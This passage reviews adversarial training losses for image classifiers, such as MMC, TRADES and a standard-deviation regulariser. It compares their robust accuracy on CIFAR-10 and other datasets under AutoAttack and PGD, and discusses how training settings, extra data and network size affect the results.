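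The gap can be larger for unusual designs. One defence keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so its predictions jump as the pixels change and the gradient becomes almost useless. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 18.5%, and Square Attack caused nearly all of the drop. When Croce and Hein allowed Square Attack twice as many queries and ten random starts, accuracy on a sample of 500 images fell to 8.0%.

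## How much does the loss add inside adversarial training?

A loss that fails on its own could still help a network that trains on perturbed images. Pang and colleagues adversarially trained the same 32-layer ResNet with cross-entropy and with the Max-Mahalanobis center (MMC) loss. They perturbed the training images with ten steps of either targeted or untargeted PGD at 8/255. The table gives percentage accuracies on CIFAR-10. The last two columns are for untargeted PGD with 50 steps.

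| Training attack | Loss | Unaltered | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | Cross-entropy | 83.7 | 47.8 | 16.0 |
| Targeted | MMC | 83.0 | 53.5 | 45.1 |
| Untargeted | Cross-entropy | 80.9 | 53.9 | 21.5 |
| Untargeted | MMC | 81.8 | 55.0 | 27.7 |

At the usual budget, the MMC loss added 5.7 points with targeted training attacks but only 1.1 with untargeted ones. Switching from targeted to untargeted training attacks while keeping cross-entropy added 6.1 points, so the choice of training attack mattered at least as much as the loss. The table has no error bars, so the 1.1-point gain could partly reflect chance.

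The largest gain, 29 points at 16/255, looks inflated. Doubling the perturbation budget lowered the cross-entropy network's accuracy by 31.8 points but the MMC network's by only 8.4. The untargeted attack on the MMC networks again pushed each feature away from its class centre, which does not necessarily bring it closer to the decision boundary. Under 50-step targeted PGD at 8/255, the order of the same two networks reversed, with accuracies of 69.8% for cross-entropy and 67.0% for MMC.

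Croce and Hein then ran AutoAttack on an adversarially trained MMC ResNet-32 and measured 43.48% robust accuracy, compared with a reported 55.0%. Accuracy was 57.07% under AutoAttack's cross-entropy attack, but the targeted DLR attack alone reduced it to 43.50%. They did not test a matching cross-entropy network, but most ordinary adversarially trained networks in their evaluation scored between 2.5 and 5 points below their reported accuracy. A similar drop would take the cross-entropy network from 53.9% to about 49–51%, well above MMC. This estimate is rough, but it suggests that MMC made the network harder to attack with PGD without making it more robust.

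### Other losses under AutoAttack

The same 2020 evaluation covers several other methods. In the table, WRN-34-10 is a wide ResNet with 34 layers, each ten times the standard width. Accuracies are percentages on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, except for TRADES, where the budget was slightly smaller, at 0.031.

| Training | Network | Unaltered | Originally reported | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
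| With extra unlabelled images | WRN-28-10 | 89.69 | 62.5 | 59.53 |
| Standard, with early stopping | WRN-34-20 | 85.34 | 58 | 53.42 |
| TRADES | WRN-34-10 | 84.92 | 56.43 | 53.08 |
| Triplet loss | WRN-34-10 | 86.21 | 50.03 | 47.41 |
| Standard (Mądry and colleagues) | WRN-34-10 | 87.14 | 47.04 | 44.04 |
| MMC loss | ResNet-32 | 80.89 | 55.0 | 43.48 |
| Max-margin training | WRN-28-4 | 84.36 | 47.18 | 41.44 |

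The networks and training settings differ, so the rows do not isolate the effect of the loss. For example, the MMC network is much smaller than the wide ResNets. The second row comes from Rice and colleagues, who used standard adversarial training but saved the network when its robust accuracy on held-out images peaked. Adversarially trained networks overfit strongly after that point. With a wider network, this matched TRADES without a new loss.

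Some methods did worse than any in the table. Four papers reported robust accuracies of 57% to 69% for five networks, but AutoAttack reduced these to between 27% and 37%. All five networks were less robust than the standard network they were reported to improve on.

This evaluation does not include hypersphere embedding. Pang and colleagues concluded that it strengthened every kind of adversarial training they tried, but in the later comparison by Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues it did not improve PGD training under AutoAttack.

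### The training recipe

Even two networks of the same design can be hard to compare, because they may have been trained with different settings. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) lists the settings behind 21 adversarial training methods. The triplet network trained for 80 passes through the data in batches of 50 images, and the standard network for 200 passes in batches of 128. Max-margin training began with a learning rate of 0.3, and MMC with 0.01. The strength of weight decay varied fivefold across the list, and changing it slightly can lower robust accuracy by more than seven points.

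Their study began with a finding by Rice and colleagues that early stopping gave standard adversarial training almost all the gains of newer methods, including TRADES. But the TRADES code also stopped training early, and the explanation turned out to be differences in other settings. TRADES used a weight decay of 0.0002, while Rice and colleagues used 0.0005. The two also used different starting points for PGD and ran batch normalisation in different modes while generating adversarial examples. Together, these choices changed robust accuracy by about five percentage points.

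With well-chosen settings, a WRN-34-10 trained with standard adversarial training and cross-entropy reached 52.19% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. That is 8.2 points above the network of Mądry and colleagues, which has the same design and loss, and 4.8 points above the triplet network. Much of the triplet network's 3.4-point advantage over the Mądry network may therefore come from being trained for less time, which can limit overfitting as early stopping does.

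Pang and colleagues also tested label smoothing within this recipe. It moves part of the target probability from the correct class to the others, so complete certainty no longer minimises the loss. The best setting raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.51% to 49.24% for a ResNet-18, and from 52.19% to 53.00% for the WRN-34-10. For comparison, replacing gradient descent with the Adam optimiser lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy to 44.04%. These are also single figures without error bars, so the gains from label smoothing are hard to distinguish from variation between runs.

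### The TRADES loss

An attacked image that ends up in the wrong class either was misclassified to begin with or became misclassified because of the attack. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues introduced TRADES, a loss with a separate term for each kind of error:

$$L=-\log p_y(x)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

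The first term is ordinary cross-entropy on the unaltered image. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of predicted probabilities, which is zero when they are identical and grows as they differ more. The second term does not use the label. The weight $\beta$ sets the balance between accuracy on unaltered images and stability under attack.

Suppose the network gives an unaltered cat picture probabilities of 0.80 for cat, 0.15 for dog and 0.05 for ship, and an attack changes them to 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05. The cross-entropy term is 0.22 and the divergence is 0.21. With $\beta=5$, the total loss is 1.28. Most of it comes from the divergence penalty, even though the network still classifies the perturbed picture correctly.

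The divergence affects the two images differently. Write $a_i$ and $p_i$ for the logits and probabilities of the unaltered image, and $b_i$ and $q_i$ for those of the perturbed one. Differentiating gives

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}}{\partial b_i}=q_i-p_i,\qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}}{\partial a_i}=p_i\sum_j p_j\big[(a_i-a_j)-(b_i-b_j)\big].$$

The first expression is the gradient of cross-entropy on the perturbed image, with the original image's probabilities in place of the one-hot label. In the example, the gradient is −0.30 for cat and 0.30 for dog, so a training step raises the perturbed image's cat logit and lowers its dog logit.

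For the unaltered picture, the penalty's gradient is about 0.21 for cat and −0.20 for dog, so the penalty makes the network less sure that the picture shows a cat. The cross-entropy term has the opposite effect, but its gradient for cat is only −0.20, compared with $5\times0.21$ from the weighted penalty. This helps to explain why TRADES often lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

The second expression is also the gradient of a squared error,

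$$\frac14\sum_i\sum_j p_ip_j\big[(a_i-a_j)-(b_i-b_j)\big]^2,$$

if we treat the weights $p_ip_j$ and the perturbed logits as constants. It compares the gap between every two logits before and after the attack. In the example, the cat–dog gap shrinks from 1.67 to 0.11, and this pair has a weight of $0.80\times0.15=0.12$. If the network were 99.9% sure of the cat, the weight could not exceed 0.001, and this part of the loss would almost vanish.

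Cui, Tian and colleagues based their decoupled Kullback–Leibler divergence loss (2023) on this separation into a cross-entropy and a weighted squared error. The separation lets researchers adjust the strength of each part.

Two later methods modify the divergence in other ways. *RegMix* (2025) applies it in both directions between two sets of predictions on adversarial images, so neither set serves only as the target. *D2R* (2025) combines it with a plain squared error, on the grounds that the divergence reacts to subtle changes in probability while the squared error measures the overall deviation.

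### Comparisons with the other settings fixed

In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), Gowal, Qin and colleagues trained WRN-28-10 networks with standard adversarial training, TRADES and MART, all under the same schedule. They used early stopping on a separate validation set and tested the networks with a combination of AutoAttack's main gradient attacks and MultiTargeted, which targets each wrong class in turn. The table gives percentages on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for training with and without extra unlabelled images.

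| Training | Robust, CIFAR-10 only | Robust, extra images | Unaltered, CIFAR-10 only | Unaltered, extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50.80 ± 0.23 | 58.41 ± 0.25 | 84.85 ± 1.20 | 90.93 ± 0.25 |
| TRADES | 51.91 | 59.45 | 82.74 | 88.36 |
| MART | 51.93 | 58.25 | 80.51 | 90.45 |

TRADES added 1.1 points without the extra images and 1.0 with them, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by two to three points. The figures for standard training are averages over ten runs, whereas for TRADES and MART, Gowal and colleagues trained two networks and kept the one that did better on the validation set. Keeping the better network could account for one or two tenths of a point, so the gain from TRADES is probably real. MART's gain disappeared with the extra images. MART also tended to mask gradients. A much larger network trained with it had 71.08% accuracy under 20-step PGD but 60.63%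 under the stronger attacks.

A more recent comparison repeats every training run. Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024), in *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, added a term that rewards a gap between the probability of the correct class and the others:

$$M=\sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k}(p_k-p_y)^2}.$$

Training subtracts $\beta M$ from the loss, with $\beta=3$ in the main experiments, but only for perturbed images that the network still classifies correctly. On a misclassified image, increasing $M$ could further lower the probability of the correct class.

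They used the same learning rate, batch size and weight decay for every method and trained each network three times with different random seeds. These are the accuracies under AutoAttack, in per cent, with standard deviations:

| Network and dataset | Standard | Standard with $M$ | TRADES | TRADES with $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10, CIFAR-10 | 51.92 ± 0.09 | 53.57 ± 0.08 | 53.07 ± 0.13 | 54.21 ± 0.07 |
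| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 47.95 ± 0.12 | 49.56 ± 0.07 | 48.96 ± 0.11 | 50.80 ± 0.09 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 43.23 ± 0.05 | 45.95 ± 0.05 | 43.96 ± 0.06 | 46.51 ± 0.08 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 24.07 ± 0.15 | 26.38 ± 0.10 | 24.65 ± 0.06 | 26.45 ± 0.04 |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 45.95 ± 0.12 | 47.15 ± 0.05 | 46.45 ± 0.07 | 49.21 ± 0.03 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 17.91 ± 0.09 | 20.01 ± 0.08 | 16.82 ± 0.09 | 19.71 ± 0.10 |

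The new term added between 1.1 and 2.9 points in all twelve comparisons, far more than the variation between runs. TRADES alone added about one point to the two ResNets on CIFAR-10, in line with the earlier result, but lost one point on Tiny ImageNet. $\beta$ was tuned on a validation set. For the WRN-34-10 with standard training, every value from 1 to 5 beat the baseline, though the gain fell to 0.8 points at $\beta=5$.

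The reason for the improvement is less clear. Fakorede and colleagues say that the term widens the gap to the incorrect classes, but $M$ is not a margin in the usual sense. With three classes and a correct probability of 0.6, $M$ is 0.40 if the other two classes have 0.2 each and 0.45 if one has all 0.4. The term therefore favors the case in which the most likely incorrect class has a higher probability.

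The apparent gain also depends partly on the attack. The term improved the WRN-34-10 with standard training by 2.5 points against PGD with the Carlini–Wagner loss, which uses the logit margin, but by 1.65 points against AutoAttack. Fakorede and colleagues also built an attack that minimises $M$, but they report its results only for networks trained without the term.

In that experiment, a ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training kept 52.8% accuracy when PGD maximised cross-entropy and 68.0% when it maximised the Kullback–Leibler divergence. TRADES normally makes its training images with the weaker Kullback–Leibler attack, so comparing it with standard adversarial training changes both the training images and the loss.

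The same paper compares other methods on the WRN-34-10. MAIL, which reweights the training images, had 60.49% accuracy under 20-step PGD, more than four points above standard training, but only 47.11% under AutoAttack, almost five points below standard training. Three methods that the paper describes as state of the art, LAS-AT, Randomize-AT and CAT, reached between 53.5% and 54.2%, at best about one point above TRADES.

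### Gains from data, scale and weight perturbation

Changes that keep the same loss function have often brought larger gains. The table gives robust accuracies on CIFAR-10, in per cent. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) perturbs the network's weights as well as the images, shifting the weights in a direction that increases the loss before each update.

| Change | Loss | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
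| Larger network, WRN-28-10 to WRN-34-20 | Cross-entropy | 50.80 | 52.91 |
| Up to 500,000 extra images, WRN-28-10 | Cross-entropy | 50.80 | 58.41 |
| AWP, WRN-34-10 | TRADES | 52.7 | 56.2 |

The first two rows come from Gowal and colleagues. An ordinary classifier labeled the extra images, which came from a large collection of small photographs. These images added 7.6 points, about seven times what TRADES added in the same experiments. This gain fits Schmidt and colleagues' argument that robust learning needs more examples.

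Gowal and colleagues combined a larger network, a smoother activation function and weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the weights during training. They reached 57.20% robust accuracy without extra images and 65.88% with them, both records in 2020. Weight averaging alone helped about as much as TRADES did.

The figures for AWP come from *S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026). Compared with these figures, the gains from the $M$ term look smaller when it is combined with AWP. Fakorede and colleagues report that the term improved on AWP with standard training by 2.8 points, taking the WRN-34-10 to 56.71%. With TRADES and AWP, the term gave 56.82%, only 0.6 points above what Jin and colleagues measured without it.

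S2O penalises correlations among the network's weights, which it estimates from the outputs of the last layer. It has no term for class centres or margins, yet it raised the accuracy of TRADES under AutoAttack by 0.9 points for a ResNet-18 and 1.4 for a WRN-34-10. A gain of one or two points does little to confirm the theory behind a particular loss, because different penalties can produce gains of that size. When Jin and colleagues added S2O to TRADES with AWP on the WRN-34-10, accuracy fell from 56.2% to 55.9%. Their tables have no error bars, so the smaller gains and this drop are both uncertain.

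Synthetic images now provide much of the extra data. A diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, can produce a million new images after training on the CIFAR-10 training set. Jin and colleagues list two WRN-28-10 networks trained with such images, with 60.7% and 61.0% accuracy under AutoAttack. Both score about nine points higher than the same design trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10 alone, although the training recipes also differ. Fine-tuning the better network with S2O for five passes added 0.4 points.

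The best results have risen much further since. On CIFAR-10, Bunzel's 2026 compilation lists 75.28%, and Wang reported 76.4% with a new classifier the same year. On ImageNet, Croce and Hein measured 27.6% at 4/255 in 2020, using 1,000 images. The ImageNet network Wang started from in 2026 had 58.3%.
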